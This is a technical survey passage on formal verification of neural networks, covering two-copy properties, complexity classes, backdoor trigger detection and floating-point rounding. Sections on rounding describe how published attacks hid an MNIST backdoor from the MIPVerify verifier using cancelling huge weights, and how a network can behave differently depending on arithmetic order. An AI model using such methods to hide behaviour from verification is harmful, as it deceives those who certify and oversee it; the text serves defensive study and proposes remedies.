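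In deeper networks, the slope contains products of these 0-or-1 variables and the slopes of earlier layers. Linear constraints can exactly express the product of a 0-or-1 variable and a quantity with known bounds, so the query remains a mixed-integer linear program.

A slope computed from ReLU phases can be wrong at points where a ReLU's input is exactly zero. For example, the function 0.5x, written as 1.5x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), has a slope of 0.5 everywhere. But both phases are allowed at x = 0, and treating both ReLUs as active there gives a slope of −0.5. The paper's method moves every counterexample into the interior of a linear region, where the slope is well defined.

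The input region is still the whole domain, even without the second copy. For ordinary networks with two hidden layers of 32 to 64 units, the paper found that almost every ReLU could be in either phase.

### Fairness and robustness everywhere

Fairness with respect to a protected feature takes the same two-copy form. Suppose a network grants a loan when its score s is at least 0. The two copies share every input except gender, and the query constrains their scores to s ≥ 0 and s' < 0. *CertiFair* (2022) verifies fairness this way, on a product network built from two copies. For a classifier with ten classes, the violation has 90 alternatives, one for each ordered pair of distinct classes (j, k), where j scores highest in the first run and k scores higher than j in the second.

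An UNSAT result proves that changing gender alone never changes the decision. The network could still discriminate through a correlated feature such as a postcode, because the query holds that feature equal in both runs.

A stricter property, non-interference, requires the output to stay exactly the same when a secret input changes. Wurm considers it too brittle for trained networks, which will usually violate it by a margin too small to matter. Allowing the two outputs to differ by up to δ avoids this problem and still needs only one query.

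Robustness over a whole domain has a more serious problem. The obvious definition is that no two inputs within ε of each other get different classes. But on a connected domain, such as a box, a chain of short steps leads from any input to any other, so every input must get the same class. Researchers have proposed several ways to weaken the definition:

- **Limit the change in the scores.** Fukuda and colleagues require that inputs within ε of each other give scores within δ. In the running example, changing each input by at most 0.1 changes y by at most 0.2.
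- **Add an output for "not robust here".** Pairs in which either input receives this label do not count as violations.
- **Compare only confident answers.** Athavale and colleagues require two nearby inputs to get the same class only if the network's confidence in at least one of them is above κ. This lets the class change where confidence is low.

Confidence here means the largest softmax probability. Athavale and colleagues replace the softmax with linear bounds, so their query is no longer exact. They also run a binary search for the lowest κ at which the property holds.

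### Comparing two networks

Engineers often compress a network by removing connections or rounding its weights, and then want to know whether it still behaves like the original. The query is whether some input x, given to both networks, produces outputs that differ by more than ε or, for a classifier, different classes. Neither condition implies the other, since the scores (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) are close but give different classes, while (10, 0) and (5, 0) are far apart but give the same class.

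Suppose we compress the running example by changing the second ReLU to ReLU(x1 − 0.9·x2). Its output rises by at most 0.1·x2, so the two networks never differ by more than 0.1. But the original network's outputs range from 0 to 1 and the new network's from 0 to 1.1, so a verifier that compared only these ranges could prove only that the networks differ by at most 1.1. *SimCert* (2026) describes methods that avoid this by passing both networks' values through the layers together, which gives tight bounds when the weights differ only slightly.

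Exact equality can be easier to check than approximate equality. Stargalla and colleagues show that a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether two networks with one hidden layer compute the same function. The difference between the two networks is also a network with one hidden layer. Each ReLU in it bends the function along one hyperplane, and only ReLUs with the same hyperplane can cancel that bend. If all the bends cancel, the difference is affine, and checking n + 1 suitable points shows whether it is zero. With two or more hidden layers, the problem is coNP-complete.

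Deciding whether two networks' outputs can differ by at least a given tolerance is already hard with one hidden layer. Sälzer and Lange construct a network with one hidden layer whose output can reach 1.5 exactly when a logic formula is satisfiable. We can add a constant C large enough to keep the output positive and compare the result with a network that always outputs 0. The two outputs can differ by at least C + 1.5 exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

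*Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) stated that finding an input on which the outputs of two ReLU networks differ by at least ε is NP-complete in general. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) points out that the 2021 paper's argument for membership in NP had the same gap as the original argument for single networks. It also proves that finding an input on which two networks choose different classes is NP-complete, which needed a separate proof because one score must be strictly larger than another.

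### Several networks in VNN-LIB 2.0

Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB allowed only one network per query, so users had to merge the copies into a single ONNX file. Roy and colleagues object that solvers then could not share bounds between the copies, and that the verified file was not the deployed one. In version 2.0, the monotonicity query for x1 is:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

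(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input  V real [2])
  (declare-output W real [1]))

(assert (>= X[0] 0.0))
(assert (>= V[0] X[0]))
(assert (<= V[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 1.0))
(assert (== V[1] X[1]))
(assert (< W[0] Y[0]))
```

The line `(equal-to f)` means that both declarations refer to the same model file. Two different files that compute the same function do not qualify. The line `(isomorphic-to f)` means that the two networks have the same graph but possibly different weights, as with a network and its retrained or quantised version. Their inputs and outputs must have matching shapes but can have different number types. If neither line is present, the networks can be unrelated.

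The declarations tell the solver that a bound it derives for one network may help with the other, but they don't change the mathematical question. A tool can report through its command line that it accepts only single-network queries, so support for the standard doesn't guarantee support for these properties. Proposed extensions include network derivatives, which would let users write the slope version of monotonicity directly.

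### When one query is not enough

A VNN-LIB query is always a single "there exists" question. Two-copy properties fit this form because negation turns "for all x and for all x'" into a single block, "there exist x and x'". Wurm proves that monotonicity, fairness and non-interference are coNP-complete for ReLU networks, just like properties of a single run.

Backdoors raise a different kind of question. An attacker who supplies training data can teach an image classifier to respond to a trigger, such as a small patch of fixed pixel values, by choosing the attacker's class whatever the rest of the image shows. To check for a trigger, one has to ask:

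does there exist a patch such that, for all images, the network gives the target class when the patch is present?

In the running example, suppose the target class is "y is below 0.5" and the attacker controls x1. Setting x1 = 0.25 is a trigger because it keeps y at or below 0.25 for every x2. An attacker who controls only x2 has no trigger, because x1 = 1 gives y = 1 whatever x2 is.

An ordinary query could find a patch and one image that together give the target class, but a trigger must give that class on every image. An ordinary query can test a fixed patch by searching for an image that gets another class, and UNSAT means that the patch is a trigger. If each pixel of a patch can take finitely many values, a verifier could test every patch this way. This takes 512 queries for a 3×3 patch of black and white pixels, but 2^72, about 5 × 10^21, with 256 grey levels.

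### The quantifier prefix and the polynomial hierarchy

The polynomial hierarchy classifies problems by how often "there exists" and "for all" alternate. Its first level contains NP, whose problems have a single "there exists", and coNP, whose problems have a single "for all". Second-level problems have two blocks of quantifiers, either "there exists … for all" or "for all … there exists", and each further level adds another block. A two-block problem resembles a game in which one player chooses a patch and the other then looks for an image that defeats it. Most complexity theorists believe that every level contains problems that lower levels do not.

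Sontag's *Real addition and the polynomial hierarchy* (1985) proves that deciding sentences of linear real arithmetic with k alternating blocks of quantifiers is complete for level k of the polynomial hierarchy, in the same sense that the one-network query is NP-complete.

Wurm uses the theorem to classify questions about networks that fit the schema

Q1 p, Q2 x: Φ(N_p, x)

Q1 and Q2 each stand for "there exists" or "for all", x is an input, p is a change to the situation (such as a patch), and Φ is a linear condition on the network's values. If the activations are piecewise-linear, the earlier translation into linear real arithmetic applies. The hidden values add variables but no alternations, because the inputs determine them and they can join an existing quantifier block. The property's quantifiers therefore give an upper limit on its level. Showing that a problem is as hard as its level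 allows requires a separate proof.

| Question about a ReLU network | Quantifiers | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Can an input give a forbidden output? | there exists | NP-complete |
| Is the network monotone, or fair? | for all | coNP-complete |
| Are any two inputs with outputs in a given set at most δ apart? | for all | coNP-complete |
| Does a patch with finitely many pixel values force one class? | there exists, for all | complete for the second level |
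| Does a patch with real-valued pixels force one class? | there exists, for all | in the second level, hardness open |
| Can a small change alter the class of every input? | for all, there exists | in the second level, hardness open |

The third row concerns privacy. If all inputs that give a certain output lie close together, publishing the output nearly reveals the input.

### Why triggers are harder than robustness

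To prove that trigger detection is complete for the second level, Wurm builds a network that counts the true clauses of a logic formula. The patch pixels hold some of the formula's variables, and the other pixels hold the rest. Take the formula

(u or v) and (u or not v)

where u is the patch and v is the rest of the image. The network gives the target class when the count is below 1.5. If u is false, one clause needs v and the other needs "not v", so at most one is true and the target class always wins. Setting u to false is therefore a trigger. In general, a trigger exists exactly when some choice of the patch variables leaves the formula unsatisfiable, and deciding this is a standard complete problem for the second level.

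Wurm's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide every trigger question with polynomially many robustness queries and polynomial-time work of its own, unless the higher levels of the hierarchy all collapse to a lower one. Trying every patch does not contradict this, because the number of patches is exponential. Practical scanners search heuristically for promising patches and test each one. The theorem concerns the worst case and does not show that any particular trained network is hard to scan.

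The proof depends on the pixels having finitely many values. In Wurm's network, a variable set to 1/2 makes both u and "not u" count as false. The clause "u or not u" is true for both allowed values of u, so a network built from it has no trigger. But setting u to the real value 1/2 brings the count to zero and acts as a trigger. Wurm suggests this may explain why scanners that search over continuous pixel values sometimes report triggers that nobody planted. The example shows that such errors are possible, but does not show that they cause the false reports seen in practice.

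### Uncertain weights

In all these questions the weights are constants. But radiation or an attacker can flip bits in a chip's memory, and analog hardware stores each weight only approximately. To check that a network is safe despite such faults, we have to treat the weights as unknowns too. A weight times an input is then a product of two unknowns, and each further layer multiplies the result by another unknown weight.

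This makes verification hard even for networks whose nodes all compute the identity. Take such a network with its input fixed at 1. Two connections with unknown weights a and b, each between 1/2 and 2, produce the values a and b. A third unknown weight q appears on two connections, one from the input, which produces q, and one from the node with value a, which produces q·a. Let the query require these linear conditions on the outputs:

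- q = b
- q·a = 1
- b + b = a

Together they give a·b = 1 and a = 2b, so b = 1/√2 ≈ 0.707 and a = √2 ≈ 1.414. The answer is SAT, but only irrational weights satisfy the constraints, so no list of fractions can serve as a certificate. With fixed weights, one linear program would be enough.

Sums and products like these can encode any system of polynomial equations and inequalities. Wurm uses this to prove that the query is complete for the existential theory of the reals, the class of problems equivalent to asking whether such a system has a real solution. This class contains NP and is probably larger. If it is larger, no general translation of polynomial size can turn these queries into mixed-integer linear programs, the form that many exact verifiers use.

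The problem stays hard under tighter manufacturing tolerances, because the theorem still holds when each weight's range shrinks in proportion to any fixed power of 1/P, where P is the number of weights. The theorem requires some weights to appear on two connections, as in convolutional layers. Wurm leaves open the cases where every weight appears only once or where only one weight is uncertain. Soltanalian's result about random noise concerns a different problem, in which the noise is fixed before the verifier starts.

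The difficulty also depends on the weights varying continuously. If each stored weight can take only finitely many values, the query is back in NP, because a certificate can list the faulty weights and an activation pattern, and a linear program can check the rest.

The same distinction applies to repair, where an engineer looks for a small change to the weights that makes a property hold for all inputs. With finitely many values per weight, this question is in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. With continuous weights, Wurm can place it only in the corresponding class for polynomial arithmetic over the reals. Repair tools typically search over continuous weights and then round the result. Rounding can break the property, so the rounded network must be verified separately.

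## Real-number answers and floating-point programs

Most exact verifiers treat a network as a function on the real numbers. The deployed network is a program that rounds the result of nearly every operation, so a proof about the function may not hold for the program.

### How rounding changes the function

Networks commonly use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have a sign, an exponent and 24 significant binary digits. The gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size, from about 0.0000001 just above 1 to 8 near 10^8. The processor rounds the result of each operation to the nearest number in the format.

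For x between 0 and 1, the function ReLU(10^8 + x − 10^8) equals x in real arithmetic. A 32-bit floating-point program that works from left to right rounds 10^8 + x to 10^8, because the next number it can represent is 10^8 + 8. It then subtracts 10^8 and returns 0 for every such x. A program that first cancels the two large terms returns x.

A real-number answer can therefore be wrong about the program in either direction. The query "can the output exceed 0.5?" is SAT for the real function but UNSAT for the left-to-right program. For 1 − ReLU(10^8 + x − 10^8) with x between 0.6 and 1, the same query is UNSAT over the reals, because the output never exceeds 0.4, but SAT for the program, which always returns 1.

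With ordinary weights the errors are much smaller, but they can still matter near a threshold. In the running example, (0.95, 0.5) is a witness for y ≥ 0.9, with y exactly 0.9. No 32-bit number equals 0.95, and the nearest one is about 0.949999988. For that input, the result depends on the order in which the program computes the first ReLU's input, x1 + x2 − 1:

| Calculation | y | y ≥ 0.9? |
|---|---|---|
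| exact arithmetic | 0.899999976 | no |
| 32 bits, (x1 + x2) − 1 | 0.900000036 | yes |
| 32 bits, (x1 − 1) + x2 | 0.899999976 | no |

Deployed programs vary in this way. *TAO* (2025), a paper about checking such computations, lists as causes the order of additions, the merging of several operations into one, and the scheduling of parallel work.

Rounding also breaks properties that verifiers rely on. The softsign function, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases as x increases, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that its 32-bit version can. It returns 0.9375 at x = 15 but about 0.93749994 at the slightly larger x = 15.00000286, because rounding makes the denominator increase by more than x does. Similarly, a ReLU network's floating-point program is not exactly affine on an activation pattern, so one linear program per pattern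 no longer describes it.

### Rounding inside the verifier

A verifier's answer can be wrong about the deployed program for two separate reasons. The verifier may make rounding errors and give a wrong answer about the function the network defines over the real numbers. Even if that answer is right, it may not hold for the program, which computes a different function because it uses floating-point arithmetic.

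The first gap exists because most solvers use floating point for speed. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, exploited it in MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier that Tjeng and colleagues built. Their network contains a neuron that computes

ω − ω + 1

for some inputs, where ω is a huge weight. The network adds the bias of 1 last, so it gets the correct result, 1. A solver may add the terms in another order. In 64-bit arithmetic, which has 53 significant binary digits, it can then lose the 1 if ω is above 2^53. The neuron appears to output 0 everywhere, which hides every input in one of the two classes.

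They tested 500 versions of the network with each of 17 values of ω, from 2^54 to 2^70, and three solvers. The correct answer was always SAT, but MIPVerify returned UNSAT every time. They also built networks that spread ω over 20 or 50 layers as a product of moderate weights, because weights as large as ω are easy to notice. With 20 layers and ω = 2^54, for example, the typical weight is about 6.5. On these networks, MIPVerify again returned UNSAT with all three solvers whenever ω was above 2^54, and in more than 92% of cases at 2^54.

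The researchers then used the neuron as a switch for a backdoor in an MNIST classifier. If the top-left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the network shifts its answer to the next digit. That pixel is 0 in every MNIST image, so ordinary tests never trigger the backdoor, but an attacker who may change each pixel by up to 0.1 can trigger it on any image. Every test image therefore had a violation, but MIPVerify reported violations for 4.38% of them, the same figure as for the original classifier.

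Zombori and colleagues also found that randomly changing every weight by up to one part in a billion defends against this attack. The two copies of ω then no longer cancel, and their difference is far larger than 1. About half the time this disables the backdoor permanently. Otherwise the backdoor still works, but the verifier can detect it. In one such network, MIPVerify found violations for 98.3% of the test images. The noise did not change the original classifier's accuracy or its verification results. The researchers expected other numerical attacks to get around this defence.

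### Rounding in the deployed network

An attacker who cannot alter the network can still look for inputs where rounding decides the outcome. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, did this for MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers in three steps:

1. They dimmed an image until MIPVerify only just reported it as robust. A further change in brightness of less than one part in ten million made it report a violation.
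2. They used MIPVerify to find the image in the permitted region with nearly the smallest margin.
3. They made random changes of up to 0.0000002 to its pixels, staying within the region, until the deployed program gave the wrong class.

They tried 32 images from each collection on five PyTorch implementations of the convolutional layers. The table shows how many images had a counterexample that MIPVerify had ruled out.

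| Implementation | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics card, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics card, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics card, Winograd method | 7 | 25 |

They succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. The Winograd method, which rearranges a convolution to save multiplications, had the most failures and has larger rounding errors than the others. In 18 cases the image from the second step fooled the program without any random changes. These numbers don't show how often rounding affects ordinary images, because the attack deliberately creates images with almost no margin.

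An approximate verifier can be safer here because its bounds are loose. CROWN, a forerunner of α,β-CROWN that uses linear bounds, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed ones. This protection is accidental, and Jia and Rinard defeated it with a network they designed. They set one neuron's bias so that its maximum input was zero in exact arithmetic, and gave the competing class a constant score of 10^−7. Rounding could then push the neuron's output above that score. CROWN certified the network, but all five implementations had counterexamples.

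An attacker who designs the network can also make its behaviour depend on where it runs. Consider a switch

s = 1 − ReLU(10^8 + 1 − 10^8)

in which neurons with constant outputs supply the large numbers.

| Where the network runs | s |
|---|---|
| exact arithmetic | 0 |
| 64-bit program | 0 |
| 32-bit program that cancels the large terms first | 0 |
| 32-bit program that works from left to right | 1 |

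The attacker can connect s to any unwanted behaviour, with a large negative weight that suppresses the behaviour while s is 0. A verifier with perfect arithmetic then proves that the real-number function is safe. Tests on a 64-bit computer also find nothing, but the behaviour appears when the network runs on the fourth kind of system. More precise arithmetic in the verifier cannot solve this problem, because its proof is already correct for the function it was given.

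### Adding an error bound to the property

One remedy is to prove a stronger property of the real function. Suppose the program's margin differs from the real margin by at most E on every input in the region. If the real margin is at least E on all of these inputs, the program also satisfies the property.

In the running example, the program performs four additions or subtractions. All their results lie between −2 and 2, so each rounding error is at most 2^−24, or about 6 × 10^−8. The ReLUs and the output weights of 1 do not enlarge these errors, so y is wrong by at most 2.4 × 10^−7. The property y ≤ 1.2 has a margin of 0.2, so the program satisfies it too. The property y ≤ 1 has a margin of zero, so we cannot tell from this error bound whether the program satisfies it.

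For longer sums there is a standard bound that holds for every order of addition. When a 32-bit program adds n numbers, its error is at most about

(n − 1) × 2^−24 × (the sum of the numbers' sizes)

For 10^8 + x − 10^8, this bound is about 24, far more than x itself. A verifier that used it would not certify a network that depended on the switch above. The bounds are much smaller for trained networks, but later layers can magnify the errors of earlier ones, and a verifier has to allow for the worst case at every step. The method is also incomplete because it cannot settle queries whose margin in real arithmetic lies between −E and E.

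The error bound has to match the program. Jia and Rinard point out that a guarantee for one implementation may not hold for another that uses the Winograd method or a 16-bit format, and they ask developers of sound verifiers to state which implementations their results cover. They also warn against guessing a safety allowance, such as verifying robustness at a radius of 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999. Without a proved error bound, nobody knows whether the allowance is large enough.

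The verifier's own rounding needs separate treatment. A mixed-integer solver that stores numbers as fractions would close the first gap if the program that prepares the constraints is also exact, but Jia and Rinard expected it to be too slow for large networks. A faster option is directed rounding, which always rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so the computed range contains the true one. Some approximate verifiers already used it in 2020.

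### Modelling the program exactly

A verifier can instead model every bit of the program. It represents each 32-bit number as 32 true-or-false unknowns and each operation as a logic circuit that includes the rounding. A solver then searches for bit values that satisfy the precondition and violate the postcondition. With a fixed number of inputs there are finitely many cases, so these queries are decidable. This holds even for sigmoid networks if the query includes the code that computes the exponential.

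A finite set of inputs can still be too large to test in full. There are about 1.07 billion 32-bit floating-point numbers from 0 to 1, so Manino and colleagues could check single-input networks by running them on every number in a range. The running example has two inputs, which gives about 10^18 pairs, and testing them all would take 36 years at a billion runs per second.

A bit-exact proof also applies only to one order of operations. Developers can fix the order with libraries that give the same result on every machine, but *TAO* notes that these libraries reduce speed and require engineering effort.

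Quantised networks can make the program match the mathematics. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting every activation to multiples of a number s0 and every weight to multiples of s1, so that every exact weighted sum is a multiple of s0·s1. If the program's error is always less than half of s0·s1, rounding its result to the nearest multiple recovers the exact sum. With s0 = s1 = 0.01, for example, rounding removes any error smaller than 0.00005. Binarised networks are the extreme case, and exact methods for them can be both sound and complete for the deployed network. However, developers have to train the network under these restrictions, and the rounding steps add either-or choices to the query.

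### Verifying the network as software

General tools for checking C programs already model floating-point arithmetic, so in principle they could verify a network's code directly. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a collection of 912 small C programs ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. The researchers knew the correct answer for each program, for example from exhaustive runs or from how they had built it, except for some networks converted from a competition, where they relied on other verifiers' proofs. About half the programs were safe. Each tool had 900 seconds of processor time per program.

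| Tool | Correct | Wrongly reported a violation | Wrongly reported safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 |

On average, the tools gave correct answers for 11% of the programs, incorrect answers for 3%, and no answer for the rest. They averaged 42% correct answers on single layers but less than 10% on every category of whole networks. For networks that control simulated vehicles and similar systems, only CBMC solved any instances, and it solved 80 of 296. ESBMC, the most successful tool with no wrong answers, solved 16 of 96 networks that encode logic formulas, and none of those 16 formulas had more than eight variables.

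Mathematical functions add a further difficulty because the C language does not fix the exact results of functions such as the exponential, so tools have to rely on assumptions about them. When the researchers supplied the code of one mathematical library, almost all of CBMC's and Pinaka's wrong answers on the affected programs disappeared, but most of the additional answers from CPAChecker and PeSCo were wrong.

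The benchmark has helped expose errors. After an earlier version of it appeared, ESBMC's developers removed a fault that had produced 295 wrong answers on the current collection. Progress since then has been uneven. The 2025 version of ESBMC gave 231 correct answers and ten wrong ones, while the 2026 version gave 114 correct answers and no wrong ones.

The study also gives some evidence of how often rounding matters when nobody is exploiting it. Other tools had found counterexamples to 208 properties from an earlier verification competition. Manino and colleagues translated the networks into C and reran the counterexamples, which still violated all but two of the properties. They did no similar check of the UNSAT answers, as such a check would have required a proof about the C code.

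### The complexity of finite-precision queries

Finite precision does not make the worst case easier. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) distinguishes queries by how they give the network's weights and by the language of the specification. The weights are either already in a fixed number format or given exactly, along with a format to round them to. Linear specifications are lists of linear constraints joined by "and", as before. Bit-vector specifications can refer to individual bits, for example to require that two inputs have the same last bit.

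| Arithmetic | Linear specification | Bit-vector specification |
|---|---|---|
| Exact fractions | NP-complete | not considered |
| Weights already in a finite format | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Format given in the query: fixed-point, or floating-point with a constant exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Format given in the query: any floating-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

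PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes NP and the whole polynomial hierarchy. NEXPTIME, which allows certificates of exponential length, contains PSPACE and may be larger.

The original argument for membership in NP is to guess an input and run the network on it. This argument has no gap when the weights are already in a finite format, because the format limits the input's length.

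The complexity rises to PSPACE only when the specification uses bit-vectors and the query includes the number format. The query gives the format's width as an ordinary number, so seven digits are enough to specify a million bits per value. A counterexample may then be exponentially longer than the query, which makes it too long to serve as an NP certificate. Henzinger and colleagues proved PSPACE-hardness in 2021. Alsmann and colleagues dispute the common reading of that result, that quantisation alone causes the hardness.

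The proof that polynomial memory is enough for fixed-point numbers uses an automaton that reads the inputs and outputs one bit at a time, starting from the last. It stores only its position, the carries, some information about rounding and a guessed activation pattern. Floating-point addition is harder because it first shifts one number to line up with the other, and the automaton has to store the bits in between. A constant exponent width limits the shift. Without that limit, the storage can grow exponentially, and the exact complexity is still unknown.

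The proof for linear specifications has a gap when the number format is part of the query. It assumes that a short counterexample exists. But in a million-bit fixed-point format, the constraint x = 1/3 has only one solution, the rounded value of 1/3, which takes about a million bits to write. A proof of membership in NP would need a more compact certificate here. The gap disappears if the size of the query counts the full width of the format, and it does not affect 32-bit or 64-bit hardware.

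Alsmann and colleagues conclude that sound tools for quantised networks can be built with no asymptotic overhead over real-valued solvers. But two NP-complete problems can differ enormously in how hard they are to solve in practice, as the results for C programs show. A linear program handles infinitely many real inputs at once, and no equally effective method is known for long chains of rounded operations.

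### What the query and the competition now specify

The gap between real numbers and programs used to be implicit in every query. VNN-LIB 2.0 makes the author of the query choose. The running query in an earlier section declared its variables as `real`. The alternative is to name the number format that the model uses:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X float32 [2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1]))
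```

With `float32`, the query is about the model's arithmetic, including rounding. With `real`, the solver may ignore rounding, and the query's author accepts that the answer may be wrong for the floating-point program. Roy and colleagues did not want the standard to exclude real-valued solvers, since many existing tools work that way. A query cannot mix `real` with other types. A `float32` query needs an exact definition of the model's arithmetic, which ONNX does not yet supply. Manino and colleagues note, for example, that an ONNX file does not necessarily fix the order of operations.

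The 2026 competition's organisers faced the same gap when they checked counterexamples. They ran each submitted input through ONNX Runtime 1.26.0, a standard program for running networks, on an ordinary processor, then applied the rule described earlier, which allows a tolerance of 10^−4 on the output but none on the input.

A tolerance on the input would enlarge the region and so change the question. In the running example, y ≤ 1 holds on the unit square, but an input tolerance of 0.0001 would admit the point (1.0001, 0.5), where y = 1.0002. One tool could then prove the original property while another reported a counterexample outside the square, and both answers would count as correct. The effect on the output also has no fixed limit. If a network's output rises 10,000 times as fast as its input, an input error of 0.0001 changes the output by 1.

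The output needs a tolerance because a genuine counterexample may just miss the threshold when another program runs it. For example, with the witness (0.95, 0.5) for y ≥ 0.9, rounding puts y just above 0.9 under one order of additions and just below it under the other. The tool would receive full points either way, but the witness could refute another tool's UNSAT answer only if the computed y is above 0.9.

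Ladner and colleagues describe the rule as a compromise. Fixing the program and its version makes borderline results reproducible, but another program might still classify them differently. The rule also gives the fixed program's arithmetic priority over real arithmetic. If an entrant submitted a counterexample to "the output is at most 0.5" for the function 1 − ReLU(10^8 + x − 10^8), and the runtime added from left to right, the output would be 1 instead of at most 0.4. The counterexample would be accepted without any tolerance and would count against every tool that had correctly proved the property for real numbers.
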